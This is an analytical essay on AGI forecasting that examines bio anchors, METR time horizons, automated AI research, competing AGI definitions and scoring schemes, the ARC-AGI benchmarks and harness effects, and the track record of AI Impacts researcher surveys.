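By 2026 there was enough data to check Cotra's assumptions, though not her conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) relies on a review by John Crox, who compared a later version of the model with figures from Epoch AI. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were fairly close, but she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress, which made each operation about 3.0 times as useful every year, compared with the 1.3 times or so she had assumed.

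Suppose AGI takes a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. By the resource-gap formula given at the start, developers would close that gap in about 22 years from 2020 if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about 12 if it grew 10.7-fold. Correcting only the figure for algorithms gives about 13 years, so that mistake accounts for nearly all the difference.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of programs that recognise objects in photographs. It found that the computation required to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers couldn't yet aim at it directly, as they can with a narrow test. Without that adjustment,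 her estimate would have been a factor of about 1.7 a year, still far too low. Later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become an easy one.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen part of the problem earlier. He thought algorithms would improve faster than Cotra expected. He also argued that she should have used ranges for such rates, because single values made the model's results too certain.

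In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI helps with research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, it gave 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion and finds it encouraging for forecasters, since correcting a couple of numbers was enough to produce the match. The match is weak support, because the people who now expect AGI in about 2030 have been watching the same trends. Sarma and colleagues found that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to learn from, and that no independent party routinely validates its most influential models.

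*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* is less forgiving. It compares Cotra's method with a rough estimate of the number of car dealerships in a country. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by about a factor of two, some of the errors cancel and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of four or five. This doesn't work if one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer, which, according to the essay, is true of the computation done by nematodes. Alexander had argued that the extreme anchors hardly matter, because the highest and lowest cancel out and removing them barely changes the result. The essay responds with the example of an economist who averages an ordinary growth forecast with the effects of the Second Coming and the arrival of aliens. Those two effects may cancel out too, but a prime minister would have reason to distrust the rest of the economist's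 work.

The calculation shows that nematodes didn't cause the error, but not that the central anchor is right, which nothing since 2020 has tested. From the corrected growth rate, we can work out how fast AI companies are approaching Cotra's threshold, but not whether they will have AGI when they reach it.

The two essays also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's change of method has already happened. Since 2024 developers have improved results by letting models do more computation on each question. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* calls this exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The extra computation helped GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 with probably at most about ten times the training computation, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change was too small to count. One reader defended Cotra by pointing out that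 extra computation on each question soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't rely on it indefinitely.

Some forecasters have kept Cotra's framework without the biology. Kokotajlo, for example, replaced her anchors with his own estimates of the computation that AGI would take, so the threshold depends on his judgment.

### Time horizons

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It is not how long the model can run. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025.

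If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a chosen threshold is

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Here $t$ is the wait, $D$ is the time the horizon takes to double, $H_0$ is the horizon today, and $H^*$ is the horizon the forecaster thinks AGI requires. The logarithm is the number of doublings between $H_0$ and $H^*$.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, then reaching it from 16 hours would take a 125-fold increase, or 7.0 doublings. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months, and the average since 2019 is close to 207 days. The table shows the wait in months at each rate, for this threshold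 and three others.

| Threshold | Hours of skilled work | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 89 days | Wait at 4 months | Wait at 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 167 | 3.4 | 10 | 14 | 23 |
| One year | 2,000 | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 47 |
| Three years | 6,000 | 8.6 | 25 | 34 | 58 |
| A 40-year career | 80,000 | 12.3 | 36 | 49 | 84 |

Counting from May 2026, a horizon of one working year would arrive between January 2028 and April 2030. Tripling the threshold adds 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the middle rate. At that rate, a horizon of a whole career would arrive less than two years after a horizon of one year. The doubling time matters more than the threshold, and it has changed before. The trend became steeper in 2024, around the time developers introduced reasoning models, so a forecaster who had measured it a year earlier would have used too slow a rate.

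The starting point is also uncertain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so 16 hours is a lower bound. If the true figure was 32 hours, every wait in the table is one doubling time too long. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but did not consider the result robust. Other corrections hardly matter. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, lowering recent horizons by up to 20%, which moves the dates by little more than a month at the middle rate.

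A success rate of 50% is too low for most jobs. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses a stricter threshold, 80% success on tasks that take a person a month, and estimates that AI will reach it in four years if the time horizon doubles every 170 days. Four years is 8.6 doublings, so the calculation must have started from an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about eight times as long, so requiring 80% instead of 50% adds three doublings, or nearly a year and a half. The paper cautions that four years is a long way to extrapolate, because growth in computing power will probably slow towards the end of that period.

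The same author thought that horizons might instead start to grow faster than exponentially. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last. Seven doublings would then take 21 months instead of 28, and even an infinite number of doublings would take only 40 months, because the doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. The horizon would therefore become unlimited after 40 months, and the forecaster wouldn't have to choose a threshold.

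### Speed without a destination

These calculations give similar dates for very different thresholds, but the dates are robust only if some finite horizon is enough for AGI. If AGI also requires an ability that does not come with longer tasks, such as inventing new concepts, no value of $H^*$ is right, and even an unlimited horizon on METR's tasks wouldn't be enough. The parents in the opening example could find their threshold by measuring the bed, but whether a long enough horizon is sufficient for AGI is the kind of question that a theory of general intelligence would answer.

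One reasonable argument is that a finite horizon would be enough, because most human projects take less than a year and people can divide longer ones into parts. Astral Codex Ten asks whether the average employee of an AI laboratory even stays for a year. If not, a series of workers who each stay for months can evidently do valuable research. But these workers arrive with years of experience, learn on the job, and choose which part to do next. A model that can complete any year-long task it is given may still be unable to choose tasks or keep learning between them. METR's measurements would not necessarily reveal this, because METR chooses the tasks.

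Someone who doesn't know what level of capability AGI requires can't rule out that it is close. This uncertainty leaves a significant chance of AGI within two to five years, as well as a significant chance of a long wait. It therefore doesn't justify dismissing forecasts of early AGI, although people who stress that current capabilities and the rate of progress are known, but the threshold is unknown, often use it that way. Astral Codex Ten criticises people who learn that a forecast is uncertain and then carry on as though nothing unusual will happen.

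Measured trends are more informative for shorter extrapolations. A forecast that models will complete month-long software tasks by 2028 requires only three or four more doublings of the task length METR already measures, and it can be checked fairly soon. Forecasting AGI from the same data also requires an assumption about how these tasks relate to everything else people do.

### Automated AI research as a nearer target

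Many forecasters avoid defining a threshold for AGI by predicting when AI will be able to automate AI research. If AI systems could do that work, they might find whatever is still missing for AGI, and the forecaster would not have to know what it was. Automated AI research is also easier to define than AGI, and much of the work is programming, which is mostly what METR tests.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, uses a milestone it calls the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute the milestone requires, so it resembles Cotra's model with software tasks in place of brains and genomes. The group has guessed that AI needs a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it can seriously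 speed up its own development, although it expects METR's scale to translate imperfectly into real work.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. For its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the group built two versions of an earlier model, with medians of 2027 and 2028 for a "superhuman coder". One of the forecasters kept a personal median of 2030, in case the framework was poor or left something out, and gave 2031 for AGI. In July 2025, after corrections to the model, the forecaster moved the AGI date to 2033. In its mid-2026 update, the group said its timelines had become slightly shorter and that better modelling and evidence had made it somewhat more confident.

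The companies' own figures suggest that AI already does much of the routine work. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

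All of these are companies' accounts of their own products, and none of them measures how much faster research has become. If AI takes over a share $p$ of researchers' working time and does it $s$ times as fast, while the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even if AI did its work instantly, automating 26% of working time would make research only 1.35 times as fast, and automating 80% would make it five times as fast. Neither of Anthropic's percentages is a share of working time, so the real speed-up could be larger or smaller. A company can also write far more code once code is easy to produce, which raises the percentage without making research much faster.

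Better AI should speed up AI research, which should in turn lead to better AI. If each improvement speeds up research enough to bring another half as large, the total gain approaches twice the original one. If each improvement brings another at least as large, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that this feedback is not yet self-sustaining. AI assistance could still make AGI arrive considerably sooner, but the explosive progress that a forecaster might expect as soon as AI writes most of the code has not happened.

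A more basic objection is that current models may be unable to invent what they lack. They may fall short of AGI because they can't form fundamentally new concepts, and fixing that may itself require a new concept. If so, a million copies of a model may be no more likely to find it than one. The copies would run more experiments, but mostly on ideas that people had already had. Time horizons on software tasks would give little warning of this limit, since a programmer can do months of excellent work without forming a new concept.

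Human researchers could still supply the ideas, as Demski argued, and test each one much sooner. How much this helps depends on how much of their time now goes to having ideas. If that takes a fifth of their time and AI could do the rest instantly, automation could make them up to five times as fast. If it takes half, they could become at most twice as fast, which is about what Benson-Tilsen expected. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures don't show which case is right, because they measure how much work AI does, not what researchers are waiting for.

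## The view that there is no single distance to measure

All the estimates so far treat the distance to AGI as one quantity, whether researchers measure it in missing ideas, computing power or task length. Some researchers argue that no such quantity exists. AI systems have many abilities at very different levels, people disagree about which ones AGI requires, and there is no agreed rule for combining them into one number.

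### Uneven abilities and rival definitions

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. According to *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), the best language models in October 2025 could win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On IntPhys 2, a test of intuitive physics, the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically plausible. A person who could win a gold medal would almost certainly be able to judge the videos.

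A new model can also be better than the last one in some ways and worse in others. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thought OpenAI's GPT 6.2 Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using a competitor's model. Whether GPT 6.2 Astra was closer to AGI than its predecessor depends on how much each change counts.

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, goes further and says that even people don't have general intelligence. She told Scientific American that different problems need different abilities, and that these abilities can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their fast-changing minds make them poor long-term planners. Engineers may avoid some of these conflicts by giving a machine separate parts for learning and planning. But if Gopnik is right, improving one ability won't reliably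 bring a system closer to human level in the others.

Definitions of general intelligence also differ. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compares three prominent ones. Google DeepMind grades AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. A group of 33 researchers compares AI systems with a well-educated adult on the abilities that human intelligence tests measure. The AI researcher François Chollet looks at how efficiently systems learn. Aguilera Briones argues that these are different quantities and that it would be a mistake to treat them as estimates of the same one.

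To show that the choice of definition matters, Aguilera Briones used six kinds of definition to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under three other kinds. An economic definition could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the last kind does not allow a yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so another judge might reach different verdicts. The broader prediction that a more capable model will not settle the argument if people disagree about what is worth counting is more persuasive. GPT-6 Astra did not settle it in September 2026.

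In their essay *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first test left no doubt that it worked. They expect no such moment for AGI, because businesses and institutions take a long time to adopt a new technology and no level of capability would change the world on the day a laboratory reached it. This is a good reason not to plan around the date of an announcement, but a weaker reason to think there is no fact about what a system can do, since a machine could match people at everything for years before most firms found a use for it.

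### A clear target without a clear distance

A natural reply is that "every cognitive task at human level" is a coherent target, even if progress towards it is hard to measure. A student who has to pass ten exams to graduate has a clear target. If she has passed seven, nobody can say exactly how far along she is, because the last three might be the hardest, but everyone will agree on whether she has graduated.

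The reply also gives a date a clear meaning. If $T_i$ is the date at which AI reaches human level in ability $i$, and there are $n$ abilities, then AGI arrives at the latest of these dates, and

$$P(T \le t) = P(T_1 \le t,\; T_2 \le t,\; \dots,\; T_n \le t)$$

where $T$ is the arrival date of AGI. Suppose there are ten abilities, each with a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2030. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them do is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%. If a single advance would bring all of them up together, the chance is close to 90%. A forecaster therefore has to know how the abilities depend on each other as well as how fast each is improving. The slowest ability sets the date, and it may be one that hardly anyone is working on.

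This answers the claim that a date for AGI is meaningless, but only once someone has fixed the list of tasks and the standard. Aguilera Briones points out that "human level" doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks and under what conditions. Small changes in wording can change estimates a great deal. For example, researchers' dates for HLMI and FAOL are 70 years apart.

Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement about dates, however. Sarma and colleagues found that people still disagree substantially when they use the same definition and have the same information. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

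### Ten abilities and one percentage

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to quantify the distance to AGI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This standard is less demanding than doing all human cognitive work, which no single adult can do, and it leaves out physical skills. The paper's list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many tests and seeing which scores rise and fall together.

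The list has ten broad abilities. Each is worth 10% of the total, and a system that scores 100% is AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that satisfies several constraints | 0% | 7% |
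| Working memory | Answer questions about a film after watching it | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out text quickly | 3% | 3% |
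| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The breakdown is more useful than the total. GPT-5 scored 57%, up from GPT-4's 27% about two and a half years earlier, but the scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not rise at all. Memory storage is the continual learning that many researchers say is missing. Someone who saw only the totals might extend the trend in a straight line and expect 100% around the end of 2028.

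Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so that developers can't simply train on the questions and later graders can use better tests. But the score then depends partly on the grader, and the researchers accept that different people may arrive at different totals.

The weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. Planning counts for 1% of the score, and so does the speed at which a system can move a mouse pointer, for example to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If memory storage were left out, GPT-5 would score 63%. No experiment could show which figure is right, because they all describe the same system.

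Another problem is that the list comes from human psychology. People who do well on one of these abilities tend to do well on the others, which is why a single score can be informative about a person. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) accepts the human list as a way to make a test cover varied material, but points out that using it doesn't show that the abilities of AI systems are organised in the same way. The paper cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological questionnaires. The ranking did not match how the models behaved on related tasks, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Those questionnaires measured attitudes, so the result is only indirect evidence about tests of ability, but it is a reason not to assume that a human test measures the same thing in a machine.

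Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI's abilities can be measured even though they are uneven. They say developers hide weaknesses with workarounds, such as a huge context window in place of long-term memory or a search engine in place of reliable recall. These workarounds make a system look more capable than it is and make its failures look more random. When a grader tests each ability separately, the results follow a fairly orderly pattern: models do well where there is a lot of training data and badly where the task needs mechanisms they lack.

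That is a reasonable description of GPT-5, but workarounds should arguably count. People with poor memories keep diaries, and employers care mainly whether the work gets done. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that long context windows are expensive to run and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated information. If so, a test of work over several weeks would expose the weakness without a theory of which abilities are fundamental.

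### Adding the abilities up

The most serious difficulty is adding the scores together. Suppose a system scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth. Its average is 90%, which makes it sound nearly finished. But if AGI requires every ability, the system's score should be that of its weakest ability, 0%. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, a system that totals 90% but has a form of amnesia because it has no long-term memory storage, and they recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

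Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much depends on the rule. He uses a family of averages,

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more. At $p = 0$, where the formula needs a limit, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes the $n$th root. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest ability matters. The system with nine perfect scores and a zero gets 90% at $p = 1$, 81% at $p = 0.5$, and 0% at $p = 0$ or below.

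Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. He obtained 50% at $p = 0.5$, 16% at $p = 0$, and 0% at $p = -1$. He prefers to average the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Even the 16% is partly arbitrary. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a millionth. If he had used a thousandth, the figure would have been about 31%, with no difference in what GPT-5 can do. He also considers an imaginary successor that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% on memory storage. Its ordinary average is only three points higher, at 61%, but its geometric mean rises from 16% to about 55%. Whether this improvement is a small step or most of the progress so far depends on which average is used, and no fact about the system can settle that choice.

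Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, one of Chollet's tests, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because the measures use different scales. Less than a year after GPT-5's release, another model scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, and a single comparison can't show whether Fourati's measure would have risen too.

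Adam Khoja, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, nevertheless used its breakdown to estimate the remaining distance. He and Laura Hiscott went through the abilities on which GPT-5 lost points and judged whether each would take routine research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models, or a "paradigm shift" on the scale of large pretrained transformers. They thought long-term memory storage probably needed a standard breakthrough and everything else only routine work. For the visual tasks, for instance, they cite a spatial reasoning test on which OpenAI's models went from 43.8% to 70.8% in 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%.

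Khoja and Hiscott judge that 33 of GPT-5's 43 missing points require no new idea and that the other ten require one. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. His threshold avoids the worst problem with averages, which is that they can hide a zero on one ability. A system scoring above 95% has lost fewer than five points in total, which is less than half the points for any one ability.

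However, a forecaster can't tell from the score how hard each gap will be to close. GPT-5 lost seven points on speed and ten on memory storage, and Khoja and Hiscott drew on their knowledge of the field to judge that speed is a matter of engineering and memory storage needs a breakthrough. Hassabis and Karpathy did the same with their own lists. The breakdown makes such a judgment easier to criticise, because it lists the abilities the forecaster has to account for, but it doesn't replace the judgment.

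### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet's approach is to show that a gap exists without claiming to measure all of it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he objected to judging intelligence by skill, because developers can buy skill at any particular task with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. If two people speak equally good Spanish, and one took a hundred lessons while the other took two thousand, most of us would say that the first is better at learning languages. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without its weights and its sums over possible courses of training, his formula is roughly

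$$\text{intelligence} \;\sim\; \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{GD}{P + E} \right]$$

Here $GD$ is the generalisation difficulty, how far the task goes beyond what the system has already encountered. $P$ is the relevant knowledge its designers built in, and $E$ is the relevant experience it has had. A system scores high if it can handle very unfamiliar tasks with little relevant built-in knowledge or experience.

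His tests, the ARC-AGI series, are meant to limit $P$ and $E$ by using puzzles that need only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet has also proposed that AGI has not arrived as long as people can still make tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

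The rule is attractive because it needs no list of abilities and no weights. One easy task that AI can't do shows that something is missing, but not how much, because a task can be hard for AI for a trivial reason. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. A person would hardly have noticed the difference, but the models did much worse, which suggests that the models had trouble seeing the grids as well as reasoning about them.

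ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported that at least two people had solved every task within two attempts, and that the average participant scored about 60%. A leading AI model scored 3.0% in May 2025, and in July 2026 ARC Prize verified a score of 92.5%. Chollet's rule gave the right answer in May 2025, because most people could plainly do something that AI couldn't. But using the remaining 97% to estimate how long AI would take would have given a badly wrong answer, because AI closed most of that gap in 14 months.

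### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes this as a change from passive reasoning to adapting on the fly. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize's launch paper put the best AI score at 0.50%.

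By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and ARC Prize keeps the standard one the same for every company. With it, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, which lets a model use the context management its developer designed for it. For Astra, that meant keeping its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarising long histories.

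The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness. The fair comparison is between that 7.8% and the 62.7% Astra scored on the standard harness at maximum reasoning effort. The harness still made a large difference. With OpenAI's context management and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than at maximum effort without that context management.

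OpenAI had found the same thing two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work the game out again each turn with only brief notes to help. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

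ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, and it tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It sets human level at the median number of actions among players who completed each level, so players who gave up don't affect it. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but it is right that 100% is the standard of people who succeeded. If the average is 48%, GPT-5.6 Sol was 35 points behind a typical person, and changing two settings closed 25 of those points.

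Before the launch, ARC Prize's staff, who had thought hard about what AI couldn't do, expected that even when AI solved a game, it would still need many more actions than a person to learn how the game worked. They turned out to be wrong about which part would be difficult. Within six months, Astra, with OpenAI's context management, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

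### What a solved test shows

One reading of these results is that the test measured an ability models really lacked, but the gap was small and developers closed it quickly. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently it learns to handle new environments. The model's records partly support him. Astra invented a shorthand for each game's objects and rules, and when ARC Prize let it run code in a separate experiment, it wrote small programs for particular games, including one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. It was working out how each game behaved, as the test requires.

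Another possibility is that a large gap remains and the test does not cover it. ARC Prize's earlier study of how models failed, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, described the games as a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. If that is right, passing the test is a minimum requirement for general intelligence and does not show that a model has it. ARC Prize takes this view of Astra, which it does not claim is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and they do not test whether a model remembers anything a month later. A model could therefore score 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and still get zero for long-term memory storage under the scoring used by Hendrycks and colleagues.

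The third possibility is that developers closed the gap by working on this test specifically. They knew its format, and they could have produced thousands of similar games for a model to practise on. Keeping the scored games unpublished prevents a model from memorising them, but not from practising on others like them. The two settings are not evidence of this, since OpenAI already used them in its products, and they can't account for the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness. But outsiders can't see what a company trains its models on. This is a particular problem for Chollet's definition, because ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a model takes inside a game, while $E$ should also include relevant practice during training. Without knowing how much practice a model had, outsiders can't tell whether a high score reflects efficient learning or extensive preparation.

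All three explanations may be partly true, but they predict different results on new tests. The best experiment would use a model that finished training before anyone designed the test. The designers would make several kinds of task that ordinary people find easy, including new games in the style of ARC-AGI-3 and tasks quite unlike them, and run the model on all of them with its usual tools.

If the model did well on the new games but badly on unfamiliar kinds of task, the most likely explanation would be practice on the format. If it did well on every short task but could not learn a job over several weeks as a new employee does, the gap would be in something ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test. If it did well on all of these, including the job, whatever separated AI from people in March 2026 was probably small. OpenAI could also test the effect of practice directly by training two copies of a model,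 one with puzzle games in its training data and one without, and publishing both scores.

ARC Prize's plans may not provide this evidence. It is considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI's ability to improve itself, both of which most people find very hard. Under Chollet's rule, a model's failure on such a test would not show that AGI was still missing, because the task is not easy for people.

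## How accurate AI researchers' forecasts have been

Khoja and Hiscott had to judge which of GPT-5's weaknesses needed a breakthrough to fix, and every other estimate of the distance to AGI also depends on somebody's judgment at some point. Experts can have good judgment about things they can't explain, so this alone is no reason to dismiss the estimates. A strong chess player, for example, often sees the right move before she can say why it is right, and we trust her because she wins. We can likewise decide whether to trust AI researchers by checking how their earlier forecasts turned out.

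### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest-running set of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The organisers write to every author they can reach at leading AI venues, which were two conferences at first and have been six conferences and journals since 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes how they try to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions. In 2023 they paid people to take part, and the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning danger. Of those contacted, 15% took part. The organisers also looked up details of people who had not replied, and found that researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to answer. These researchers expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than others do, so a representative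 sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

The organisers collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the organisers invited 19,874 people, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The table adds Portfolio's figures for that survey to the earlier ones from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

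| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of FAOL by | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Another team surveyed researchers in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that this team reworded many of the questions, so its dates are hard to compare with these.

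The dates in the table are not simply the middle answers. Each respondent gives three points, for example the years by which HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The analysts fit a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to the points, which gives respondent $i$'s probability that HLMI arrives within $t$ years. They then average the curves of all $n$ respondents,

$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

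and report the year in which $F$ reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls. In 2016 the middle answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which would be 2116. The averaged curve gives 2136, partly because it includes respondents who answered a differently worded question.

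### Why similar questions get different dates

Half of the respondents receive fixed probabilities and name a year for each. The other half receive fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each. Both groups are describing how the probability rises over time, so their answers should give about the same date. In 2023, respondents who named years gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

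People who start with the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within ten years may give a low number and then raise it too little for later years. Curve fitting may also contribute to the gap between the two groups. If someone gives HLMI a 30% chance within 50 years, the date when the chance reaches 50% comes from the shape of the fitted curve, not from anything they said. AI Impacts combines the two groups, which is a sensible compromise, but there is no particular reason to think the truth lies between them.

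The difference between HLMI and FAOL is much larger and harder to explain. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of researchers. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, we can know before it happens that at least one of the two dates is wrong by half the gap or more. In the December 2024 survey, half the gap is 28 years.

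One explanation is that researchers think of jobs as more than their tasks. Another is the order of the questions. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, and estimated a date for that too. After considering such a hard case, they could hardly give an early date for all occupations. Respondents who estimated a date for HLMI were asked only about every task at once, and may never have thought of the hardest one. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while the FAOL respondents were not.

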